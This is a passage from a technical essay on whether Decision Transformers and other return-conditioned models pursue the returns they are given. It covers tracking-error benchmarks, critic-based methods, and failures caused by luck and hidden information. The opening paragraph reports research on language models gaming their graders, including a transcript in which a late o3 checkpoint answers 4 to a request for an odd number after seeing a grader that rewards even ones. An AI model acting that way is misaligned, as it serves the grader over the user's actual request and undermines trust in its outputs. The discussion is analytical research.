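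The studies are evidence against the idea that reward leaves only habits unrelated to reward in the network, but they do not yet refute Turner's prediction. A model that uses the grader's preferred quotation marks still completes the task, and one that breaks a promise to finish the code has not tampered with its score. The case closest to refuting the prediction is a single transcript in which a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of data reveals a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. The broader trend comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses it for another purpose.

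The contrastive test resembles changing a Decision Transformer's target return, since both change what the system treats as required for the desired score and then measure its behavior. An operator can change the target return by entering a different number, but the language model's policy has no input for the score, so the researchers needed about 20 million tokens of invented documents for each copy.

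## Does behaviour follow the requested return?

Researchers can change a Decision Transformer's target return without retraining it, so they can run one trained network with many targets and compare each target with the return achieved. A plot of achieved against requested return should follow the diagonal if the network steers towards its target, and will be flat if the target makes no difference.

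Chen and colleagues plotted achieved return against requested return for the four Atari games and for robots trained on medium-replay data, and reported a high correlation on every task. The two returns matched almost perfectly in Pong and for the HalfCheetah and Walker robots. They conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate, because in Seaquest, the only example they name, the operator could usefully request more than the best recorded episode had earned.

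A high correlation between requested and achieved return does not mean that the two match. If a model scored 40 when 20 was requested and 50 when 90 was requested, its score would rise with the request but miss both targets badly.

### The requests behind the benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues list both the target return and the raw score for each game in their original Atari benchmark, which allows a rough check. The last column below gives the score of the same network trained by plain behaviour cloning, without any return input.

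| Game | Requested | Achieved | Cloning, no request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 90 | 76.9 | 40.9 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | 2,215.8 | 2,464.1 |
| Pong | 20 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | 1,129.3 | 968.6 |

The requested return seems to have made much difference only in Breakout and Pong. The Decision Transformer achieved between 78% and 89% of each requested return, but the clone, which was given no request, did slightly better in Qbert and 86% as well in Seaquest.

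The Seaquest figures also cast doubt on the extrapolation result. The target of 1,450 was about five times the highest return in the data, so that highest return was about 290. Yet the clone, which only copies the recorded player, averaged 969. A copy should not average more than three times the player's best return, so the two figures are probably on different scales. Researchers often train Atari players on clipped rewards, which count any gain as 1, and then publish scores in the game's own points. If that happened here, a score of 1,129 may not have been higher than the best return in the data.

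For HalfCheetah, the listed target return was roughly 50 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The model scored 36.6 when trained on medium-replay data, 42.6 on medium data and 86.8 on medium-expert data. The listed settings imply that the target was the same each time. If so, the medium-expert model overshot it by more than 35 points. Its training data came from a mediocre policy and an expert one, so few recorded episodes can have scored near 50, and the model seems to have copied the expert.

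### Tracking within the range of the data

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) wanted one network that could play at any level, for example as a video-game opponent for both beginners and experts. They measured how far ordinary Decision Transformers fall short of this. For each dataset, they requested seven evenly spaced returns between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns. Three trained copies of each network ran 100 episodes per request on the robot tasks and 10 on Atari.

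Their error measure is the average distance between the requested and achieved return, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. A model that scored 50 whatever the request would have an error of about 29. The robot figures below are averages across Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots, medium-replay data | 12.7 | 3.4 |
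| Robots, medium-expert data | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Robots, medium data | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

On medium data, the ordinary Decision Transformer matched the requested return about as well as a model that ignored the request. In Qbert it did far worse. An error of 184 means it finished well outside the range of requests, presumably above it, since a Qbert score cannot go below zero. The spread between Qbert runs was also very large, at 137.

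Among the medium-replay robots, the four-legged Ant was the clearest failure, with an error of 23.2. Tanaka and colleagues plotted its return-to-go over the course of its episodes. With good steering, the return-to-go should level off near zero as the model achieves the requested return, but it fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every target they tried. The robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had reached its target.

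They traced the problem to the attention layers. The network predicts the action from the position that holds the current state, so the requested return can affect the action only if attention carries it there. The attention weights at each position add up to one, and in the first layer of the Ant model most of the weight went to earlier states and little to the returns. This suggests that the returns had little influence, but small weights can still have a large effect if the vectors they multiply are large, and the analysis covers one layer on one dataset. The straight line in the Ant episodes is better evidence that the requested return did not affect the model's actions.

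Tanaka and colleagues changed the architecture so that the network could no longer do this. They moved the returns into a sequence of their own and added an attention layer that looks only at that sequence, so all of its weight has to go to returns. A further component rescales the network's representation of each state $s$ and action using the return-to-go $\hat R$ at the same step:

$$s^{\sharp}=(1+\gamma)\otimes\mathrm{LayerNorm}(s)+\beta,\qquad \gamma=\mathrm{MLP}_\gamma(\hat R),\quad \beta=\mathrm{MLP}_\beta(\hat R)$$

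Here $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ puts the representation on a standard scale, and two small networks compute the multiplier and the shift from the return. Kumar, Peng and Levine used much the same method in 2019, when they made the target multiply the intermediate layers. On Ant with medium-replay data, the rescaling and an extra attention layer together cut the error from 23.2 to 3.5. Most of that reduction came from the rescaling, since the error rose only slightly when Tanaka and colleagues removed the attention layer.

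The training loss stayed the same, so this network still learns only to predict recorded actions. Its improvement is consistent with the view that a Decision Transformer pursues its target, since the old network may have been unable to process the target properly. It also fits the view that the system is a generative model. On that view, the old network was a poor model because it had failed to learn a relation between returns and actions in the Ant data.

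### When a weak response is accurate

Even the Return-Aligned version had an error of 20 on the medium data, so those results need a different explanation. On HalfCheetah its error was 36.3, barely better than the original's 36.9. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the trouble with Ant and HalfCheetah to an extremely uneven spread of returns in the data.

A single policy generated each medium dataset. If its episodes differ in return mainly because of random errors and starting positions, a given return is about as likely after one action as after another. The ratio $P(R\mid s,a)/P(R\mid s)$ in the conditioning formula is then close to 1 for every action, so a perfect generative model would imitate the data policy almost regardless of the return requested. A system that pursued its target would have to look for ways to score lower or higher than the data policy usually did.

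A flat line between requested and achieved return can mean different things on different datasets. On Ant with medium-replay data, it is evidence against both pursuit of the target and accurate modelling, because a changed architecture did much better with the same data. On medium data, it is mostly evidence against pursuit of the target.

A reward maximiser could also achieve the same return whatever return was requested, but the scores make this explanation unlikely. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the Decision Transformer's benchmark score was 42.6, and Chen and colleagues' behaviour-cloning baseline scored 43.1. A later method reached 65.3 from the same data, so a reward maximiser should have scored higher than the baseline.

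### Requests beyond the data

Yang and Zhang (2026) set a harder test in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. They requested returns across the whole benchmark scale for every dataset, including those whose recorded players never came near expert level. They measured the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. If the requests run evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29, and one that always scored 100 would have an error of about 58.

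Their results show roughly where the response levels off. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's error was 7.2 in Tanaka and colleagues' test, which stayed within the data, but 30.9 in this one. A model that met every request up to 36.6, the Decision Transformer's benchmark score on that data, and stayed at that level for higher requests would have an error of about 29. Nearly all of the 30.9 could therefore come from requests that the data cannot show how to meet. On the medium data, the error was 29.2. That is closer to the error of a model that always scores 42.6 (about 30) than to that of a model that follows requests up to 42.6 and stops there (about 25). Yang and Zhang report almost no sensitivity to the request in HalfCheetah.

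If a network depends heavily on the requested return, its scores can fall rather than level off when requests exceed the recorded range. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8 for the Return-Aligned version within that range, but 50.2 above it. Staying at its best score would have given an error of only about 30, so many high requests must have produced very low scores. Perhaps an unfamiliar return disrupts the rescaling in every layer. Chen and colleagues' original network relied less on the requested return, so unfamiliar values would affect it less.

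### Adding a critic

Several methods try to make behaviour follow the requested return more closely by adding a critic, a second network that estimates the return to expect after an action. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer* (2024) trains the critic first, then pushes the policy towards actions whose estimated return matches the target. In Yang and Zhang's benchmark comparison, it averages 82.4 over the nine Gym datasets, against 76.2 for the original Decision Transformer, but they did not test how closely it follows the requested return.

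A critic can also make the response worse. QT, another method from 2024, adds the critic's estimate $Q$ directly to the imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{QT}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\pi(s,R)-a\rVert^2-\eta\,Q(s,\pi(s,R))\big]$$

The first term keeps the policy's action close to the recorded action $a$. The second lowers the loss when the critic predicts a higher return for the action, whatever return $R$ the operator requested. As a result, QT scores high mostly regardless of its target. It averages 89.8 on the nine datasets, but its mean tracking error of 34.2 is the worst of the six models that Yang and Zhang tested. On Walker's medium-expert data the error is 63.7, higher than for a model that always scores 100.

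Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses the critic only to rank actions. During training it runs the policy twice on the same history, once with the recorded returns-to-go and once with all of them shifted by a random amount $\delta$. The critic's estimate for the second action should be at least as high as for the first if $\delta$ is positive, and no higher if $\delta$ is negative. The loss adds the gap between the two estimates only when they are in the wrong order. No term compares the critic's estimate with the requested return, so the policy still has to learn from imitating the records how far to shift its behaviour for a given change in the target.

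The critic learns alongside the policy. To estimate the value of a recorded step, it adds the reward received to its own estimate for the next action, which the policy chooses when asked for a higher return than the recorded one. Without this increase, the critic would mostly learn how well the agents that produced the data performed. A large increase moves its estimates towards the value of the best behaviour that the data support. Yang and Zhang found that removing the increase also worsened tracking on HalfCheetah's medium data, mostly for low requests.

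| Data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Mean of nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

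Q-ALIGN DT has less than half the mean error of the original, though the Return-Aligned version beats it on two of the three Hopper datasets. Part of the gain comes not from the critic but from a small convolution layer that Yang and Zhang added before the attention. Without that layer, the mean error rises to about 13. Yang and Zhang were testing their own method, and I expect independent tests to find a smaller lead.

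Q-ALIGN DT also transferred to a task it had not trained on. HalfCheetah's reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and requesting a higher return made the robot run faster. Yang and Zhang then used a benchmark in which the robot has to hold a given speed, and converted each speed into a requested return by linear interpolation. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142, where higher is better, against −765 for the Decision Transformer. Two methods that had trained on the speed task averaged −122 and −274. This is impressive control, but a model can achieve it in HalfCheetah by treating the requested return as a speed setting, and the number need not represent anything more inside the network.

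Yang and Zhang prove that as the requested return grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT's policy converges to choosing the action with the highest estimated value. The proof assumes a fixed critic and data that cover every action. Since operators commonly set the target above anything achievable, the model would often act as a maximiser, or close to one. Like other value-based methods, it may then overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

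The better tracking is therefore weak evidence about the original Decision Transformer. There is a good case that a Q-ALIGN DT pursues the return it is given, but estimated reward has shaped its weights, an influence absent from the original training. For the same reason, the generative description fits a Q-ALIGN DT less well. It scores 65.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data by departing from the recorded frequencies, which an accurate model of them should not do.

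### The return token in a one-layer network

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom analysed a network small enough for him to trace the effect of the requested return by hand. The task is a grid world where the player has to reach a green goal square. Reaching it earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the player takes. Walking into a wall or one of the randomly moving obstacles earns −1 and ends the episode. The training data came from a PPO agent that was still learning, so it included both good and bad play.

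The network has one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current view and the requested return. Its behaviour matched the request well at three values. It reliably failed when the requested return was −1, usually survived without reaching the goal at 0, and usually succeeded at about 0.9. Between these values, the curve of achieved against requested return was S-shaped. A request for 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8, which Bloom attributes to the training data having far more episodes near 0.8. The overshoot is therefore not evidence that the network had learned to seek reward.

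Bloom measured how much each part of the network favours "forward" over "right". The requested return enters as one number multiplied by a learned vector, and that vector favours forward by about 1.13 per unit of return. If an attention head copied the result unchanged, a request for 0.9 would favour forward and a request for −1 would favour right by a similar amount. One head attends to the return mainly when the square ahead is empty. When the square holds an obstacle or the goal, the head attends to the view instead, and what it sees there counts against moving forward.

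He also disabled parts of the network one at a time by replacing their output with its average:

| Part disabled | Request | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention head 0 | −1 | The player enters the goal from above |
| Attention head 1 | 0.9 | The player walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward layer | −1 | The player enters the goal from the left |

At a request of −1, the intact network avoids the goal from both directions but uses different parts for each. If a single internal aim, such as "finish with a low return", produced both behaviours, one might expect them to fail together. Bloom describes the network as a set of rules that each match a request and the object ahead to an action. This resembles the four-line table from Srivastava and colleagues, which reaches its target without any estimate of where an action leads.

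The network's behaviour near walls is consistent with this. An agent seeking a return of −1 could get it by walking into the nearest wall, but the model avoids walls whatever return is requested. Bloom traced this partly to how the program encodes the view, which gives each kind of object and each colour a number. The number for a wall's colour happens to produce a strong signal against going forward. Early versions of the model avoided the goal when the operator requested success, apparently because the number for an obstacle (6) is close to the number for the goal (8).

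None of these tests removed the return token, so they show which habits depend on the requested return but don't measure its full effect. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and he chose training settings that would make the network easy to interpret. A one-layer network that sees only one timestep has little capacity to plan, and the task hardly requires planning, so the absence of a goal here is weak evidence about larger models.

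Chen and colleagues found something closer to an estimate of success when they trained a larger version of the Decision Transformer to predict the return as well as the action in Key-to-Door. Its predicted chance of success changed as events unfolded, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the player picked up the key or reached the door. But the network was trained to make this prediction, and the prediction doesn't show that it preferred success.

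### A model that has to remember an instruction

Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023), studies a three-layer network called MemoryDT that reads nine timesteps. The player sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. It earns a reward only if it picks the right object before time runs out. Bloom trained the network on 24,000 episodes from a player that had mastered the task. That player acted normally in a third of the episodes, and Bloom made its choices much more random in the rest.

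When asked for a return of 0.90, MemoryDT walks to the end and turns towards the matching object. When asked for 0, it usually takes the same route but turns the other way. However, it does not speed up or slow down to match the requested return, so the request mainly affects whether it succeeds or fails, rather than the exact return it gets.

One case looks like deliberate information-gathering. When the instruction is a key and the key is in the upper position, the network's prediction at the junction is uncertain for a request of 0.90. If the program always takes the most probable action, the player turns around to look at the instruction again, then goes to the correct object. With a request of 0, the network gives an 88% probability to turning towards the wrong object, so it already has the information needed to identify the losing choice before the player looks back. A system pursuing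 0.90 might well check when uncertain, but it would not need to if it had full access to its own information. The original player may also have had the habit of looking back, and Bloom had not yet found the mechanism.

Another observation is clearer evidence against steering. Bloom's program lets a person override the player's moves. Except in the look-back case, once the person has turned the player at the junction, the network goes forward even if it preferred the other direction a moment earlier. A system pursuing a return of 0.90 would turn back from the wrong object. An accurate generative model would too, because no recorded player who walked into the wrong object earned 0.90. The network seems to continue as players usually did after a turn, which is a failure on both accounts.

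Bloom also found that pushing the player off its usual route can make the network behave like the more random of the two recorded players. The network's choices are most spread out when the requested return is 0, and it then gives some probability to useless actions, such as dropping an object it does not have. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' suggestion about what the history is for.

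Bloom used activation patching to trace the return through the network. This method runs a network on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other to see which of them restore the original output. It showed a clear path for the instruction object, from the step where the player saw it to the step where the player had to choose, but no clear path for the requested return. Copying the output of one middle layer restored 87% of the return's effect, while copying the corresponding output of the next layer restored none. Bloom suspected a mistake, or a side effect of giving the network combinations it had never seen, and wrote that he did not yet understand the model. A sequel, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), reports extensive structure in how the network encodes its surroundings, but this does not show how it uses the return.

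Bloom's listed next steps included editing MemoryDT so that it always performs well regardless of the requested return, or so that the requested return matters only when the instruction is a key. If one small edit made the network succeed in every situation, its responses to the return would probably share a mechanism. The results from the one-layer network suggest that each situation would need its own edit, in which case the responses would look more like separate mechanisms triggered by the same number.

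## When past success came from luck or hidden information

Most of the tests of requested return used Atari games and robot simulations, where an action in a given state has nearly the same result every time. Repeating a successful player's actions there usually brings success again. Repeating them can fail if the player was lucky or knew something the model cannot see. More data and larger networks do not solve this problem, because even a model that predicts the recorded players perfectly can have it.

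Suppose a game offers two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. In the training data, half the players chose each option. Every player who got 10 had gambled, so a Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 always gambles.

| Player | Gambles | Chance of getting 10 | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
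| Recorded players | 50% | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| Model with a target of 10 | 100% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Model with a target of 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Reward maximiser | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

With a target of 10, the model earns less on average than the players it learned from, even though it gets 10 twice as often (1% of the time instead of 0.5%). This is consistent with a theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which states that imitating only the successful attempts never lowers the success rate, provided that success is a yes-or-no event and the imitation is exact. If success means getting 10, the theorem doesn't rule out a lower average return. Russo warns about this mismatch where people count any return above a threshold as success.

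The theorem is also consistent with a tiny improvement. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the recorded players choose each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

The two-option game shows that the model does not maximise reward. The model could still be pursuing the return it is asked for, since gambling is the only way to get 10. A game in which the safe option also gives the requested return tests this possibility.

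### Asking for a return that the safe option guarantees

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a game with three actions, which the recorded player chose at random. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A perfect model with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

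$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx -0.17$$

A system pursuing a return of 1 would always take the safe action. The trained Decision Transformers did about as badly as the formula predicts. Even with the best target, they averaged −0.02, with a spread of 0.24 over three training runs.

The model gambles because conditioning on a return of 1 removes every episode in which the gamble lost, leaving only those in which it won. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could win every time in the real game, so it makes no sense to treat these episodes as expert demonstrations. Russo writes that imitation copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

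Paster and colleagues also prove when a request is safe from this problem. Let $z$ be a requested outcome that occurs in the data. With unlimited data, a model that imitates the episodes with outcome $z$ achieves $z$ every time if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z)=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

Learning that the episode ended in $z$ must not change the probability of any response from the environment. The gamble violates this condition because it wins half the time overall but every time in episodes that returned 1. An earlier version of the theorem used only the latest state and action. The *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) team found a counterexample, and the corrected version uses the whole history.

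Chance also affects ordinary tasks. Paster and colleagues mention conversation and driving, where much of the uncertainty comes from other people. They argue that the standard benchmarks hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. The result has held up, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes choosing risky gambles over a safe action as a failure that unlimited data would not fix.

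### Conditions for recovering a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far a perfect return-conditioned model can fall short of its target. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an episode has $H$ steps. Their guarantee has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes achieve the target return.
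- **Near determinism.** At each step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as the usual program ensures.

Under these conditions, the average shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a 10-step episode with a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points if a tenth of the recorded episodes reach the target. If only one in a hundred do, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. Rare targets are risky because luck may explain most of the episodes that reach them, even when the environment is only slightly random.

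When $\epsilon$ is zero, the shortfall is zero. If the operator also sets the target to the best achievable return, and the data contain that return, the model plays optimally. This is the clearest case in which a Decision Transformer behaves like a reward maximiser, but the operator has to know the best achievable return in advance.

When outcomes are random, sometimes no target return will make the model reliably choose the good action. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action game, the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The model chooses the good action only half the time when asked for a return of 1, and even less often when asked for 0.

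Value-based methods average over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and they do not need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return. They need data that covers the states and actions of a good policy, but not whole episodes with a high return. Their guarantees depend on other assumptions about how well the network can represent values, and their training is often unstable in practice.

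### Experiments with rare high returns

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the coverage condition separately from luck. A point moves around a plane, and the goal region lies in the centre. The training data come from a random walk that drifts towards the top right. The researchers kept the movements the same and gave them three different rewards:

| Reward | How the return-conditioned models did |
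| --- | --- |
| 1 in the goal, falling gradually with distance | well, though behind the value-based method IQL |
| 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | poorly |
| 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | never achieved a positive return |

With the penalty ring, a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so almost no recorded episodes have a positive return. The data still include movements in every direction, which a value-based method can combine into a good route, but a return-conditioned model has hardly any successful episodes to imitate.

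The results on standard benchmarks fit this explanation. In simulated mazes, where the recorded behaviour was highly random and a good route required joining pieces of several episodes, the value-based methods did much better than the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did better on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, where the 25 human demonstrations were good but not perfect, and too few for stable value estimates. With a similar dataset of 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods performed well again. None of these tasks has random dynamics, so poor coverage alone can cause return conditioning to fail.

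### Requesting an average instead of a single result

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return that each player happened to get with the average return of similar behaviour. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters, trying to group them by what the player did and not by how chance events turned out.
2. A second network learns the average return of each cluster.
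3. A Decision Transformer trains on the same trajectories, with these averages in place of the recorded returns-to-go.

The first stage is the hardest, because nobody has labelled which events were luck. The clustering network therefore trains against another network, which tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster $I$. The clustering loss is

$$-\beta_{act}\log p(a_t\mid s_t,I)+\beta_{adv}\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t,I)$$

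The first term rewards clusters that help predict the player's actions, while the second penalises clusters that help predict the environment's response, such as a cluster of winning gamblers. Without the first term, the network could put every trajectory in one cluster.

In the two-option game, ideal clusters would separate players who gambled from those who did not. The gamblers would all get the label 0.1, including those who won 10, and the others would get the label 1. An operator who asks for the highest label then gets the safe option. A deterministic game has no luck to remove, and the ideal method puts each trajectory in its own cluster, which makes it the same as an ordinary Decision Transformer.

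Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their three-action game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the recorded games come from a nearly optimal player and half from one that plays only in the rightmost column and relies on the opponent failing to block it. The other game is a short version of 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together, new tiles appear at random, and a tile of 128 wins. The data for 2048 come from a trained player and a random one. The table gives each method's average return with its best target, out of a maximum of 1.

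| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table gives the Decision Transformer a score of 0.8 in Connect Four, but its text says the model could not exceed 0.2, equivalent to winning about 60% of games. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which supports the lower figure. This discrepancy makes it unclear whether the Decision Transformer or CQL did better in this game, though ESPER beat both.

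In the game 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve its control over its score. ESPER followed its targets more closely as the data grew, and an operator could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. When Paster and colleagues trained ESPER with various settings in the three-action game, the versions whose clusters revealed more about chance events performed worse, as the theorem predicts.

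The average returns ESPER learned for 2048 matched the skill levels of the players in the data. This suggests that it succeeded mainly by distinguishing skilled players from lucky ones and imitating the skilled ones. ESPER brings the model closer to a reward maximiser, but the model still chooses among the ways of playing recorded in the data. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

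*Dichotomy of Control* applies the same principle with a different training method. It conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future that carries as little information as possible about the environment's random responses. The method guarantees that the policy achieves the return it is conditioned on, and it outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. It does not solve the problem of joining good parts of different trajectories.

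### Requesting an advantage

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) handles luck by labelling each recorded action with its advantage instead of a return. It first trains two networks on the recorded steps, one to estimate the expected return $Q$ after an action and the other to estimate the expected return $V$ from a state. It then freezes both networks and labels each recorded action with $Q-V$. A transformer learns to predict the recorded action from the history and this label. Another network learns the highest advantage available in each state, and its output becomes the transformer's target at run time, so the operator no longer has to guess a suitable one.

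In the data from the two-option game, $Q$ is 1 for the safe option and 0.1 for the gamble, and the average value $V$ is 0.55. The safe option is therefore labeled +0.45 and every gamble −0.45, including the gambles that won. A request for the highest advantage then selects the safe option. A Decision Transformer would instead be trained with the label 10 on the winning gambles.

If every action in an episode has a positive advantage over the recorded players' policy, the expected return is higher than theirs. Gao and colleagues use this standard result to explain why their method should improve on the data. An action's advantage is an average over possible outcomes, so a run of good luck in the records cannot make it positive.

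Luck can still enter through the estimates. Gao and colleagues train $V$ with an asymmetric loss, whose setting $\sigma$ controls how much more it penalises estimates that are too low than estimates that are too high:

$$L_\sigma(u)=\lvert \sigma-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\,u^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed outcome minus the estimate. At $\sigma=0.5$ the estimate settles on the average. Higher values of $\sigma$ push it towards the best outcomes in the data, so the method can improve on the recorded players instead of only evaluating them. But the loss treats good outcomes the same whether they came from good actions or from luck. In the two-option game, $V$ would settle at about 3.7 for $\sigma=0.99$, although the best option averages only 1. This overestimate would not change the ranking of the two options, since the method subtracts the same $V$ from both. In a longer game, it could make an earlier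 action that leads to the gamble look too good.

Gao and colleagues offer a second way to estimate advantages, which uses more of the rewards that actually followed each action. It doesn't require an accurate $Q$, and they found it better suited to some tasks. At one extreme setting, it is the ordinary return-to-go minus $V$, which brings back the original problem with luck.

The robot model *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* uses a simpler label that records only whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. According to *ExToken* (2026), the policy learns to act both with and without the label. A program could exaggerate the label's effect at run time, but the developers of *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* found that this can lead to overly aggressive movements and preferred to adjust the threshold. The actions still come from a network that imitates labelled data, while the value function separates good choices from lucky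 ones.

### Facts that only the recorded expert knew

The second problem can arise even in a game without chance. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who knows whether a share price is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always profits. The records contain the trades and profits but not the expert's information.

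If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these records predicts that the expert will buy half the time and sell the other half. It also correctly predicts that the expert will profit after either choice. But when the model chooses its own trade, it has no information about the price, so it profits only half the time. Conditioning the model on a profit doesn't change its choices, because every recorded trade was profitable.

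The expert's decision to buy is evidence that the price will rise. The model's decision to buy is no evidence at all, since it amounts to a coin flip. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, express this as the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden direction of the price. Someone who observes the expert buying should predict

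$$P(\text{profit}\mid\text{buy})=\sum_\theta P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy})\,P(\theta\mid\text{buy})=1$$

Someone who buys without information should predict

$$P(\text{profit}\mid do(\text{buy}))=\sum_\theta P(\text{profit}\mid\theta,\text{buy})\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The symbol $do$ marks an intervention. The two formulas differ only in the last term, where the purchase changes the probability of a rise in the first formula but not in the second. A sequence model that uses the first formula for its own actions makes the error that Ortega and colleagues call an auto-suggestive delusion.

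A learner cannot tell from the records alone which formula to use. If buying made the price rise, a purchase by anyone would be a reason to expect a rise, and the records could look the same. The learner therefore needs to know what caused what, or to try some actions and see what happens.

A standard Decision Transformer does not predict profits, so the error affects its later actions. Suppose the recorded experts usually borrowed money and bought more after a first purchase because they knew the price would rise. The model might buy at random and then, with that purchase in its history, borrow money to buy more as an expert would. It would also rarely look up information about the price, because the experts it imitates had no need to.

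### How a losing choice can look like the best one

Ortega and colleagues show the effect over time with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which machine is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has to work out which one is best as it plays.

Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and loses. The expert plays the best machine six times as often as each of the others, so when the imitator treats its own choice as an observation, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, are multiplied by six. The loss should divide these odds by three, since the best machine loses 25% of the time and the others 75%. The odds therefore double with each losing attempt, and the imitator becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best.

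Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each. When the imitator treated its past choices as observations, it settled on the best machine in only one run. In another run it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payoffs, it tried more machines at first and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs. These runs are illustrative and use an exact probability model, but the arithmetic does not depend on the small sample.

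A target return can cause the same kind of error. Ortega and colleagues point out that the operator's request is also an intervention, because the operator chooses the number without knowing the hidden facts. If high returns were common only when the expert had favourable information, a model given a high target acts as though it has such information too. The luck problem is similar, in that a request for 10 makes the model act as though the gamble has already succeeded. The hidden fact is settled before the player acts and the luck comes afterwards, but the request is not evidence about either.

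How much this matters depends on what the model can observe. If its observations reveal the hidden facts, observing and intervening give the same prediction. An Atari player and a model have mostly the same information when both observe the screen. The gap is larger when models learn from people, who often act on private knowledge, memories and intentions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that lacks information about who wrote a paper, generates the name "Maxwell", and then treats its own output as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

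An expert can remove the error by teaching the model during the model's own attempts, a method Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and takes it. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, states what the right action would have been, and training makes the model more likely to choose it. Because the history contains the model's actions and not the expert's, the model learns not to treat them as evidence of what the expert knows.

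The method does not work with existing records. If the model chooses to sell where the recorded expert bought, the record does not show what should happen next. Another record that begins with a sale will not help, because that expert may have sold for a different reason. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from records alone an open problem.

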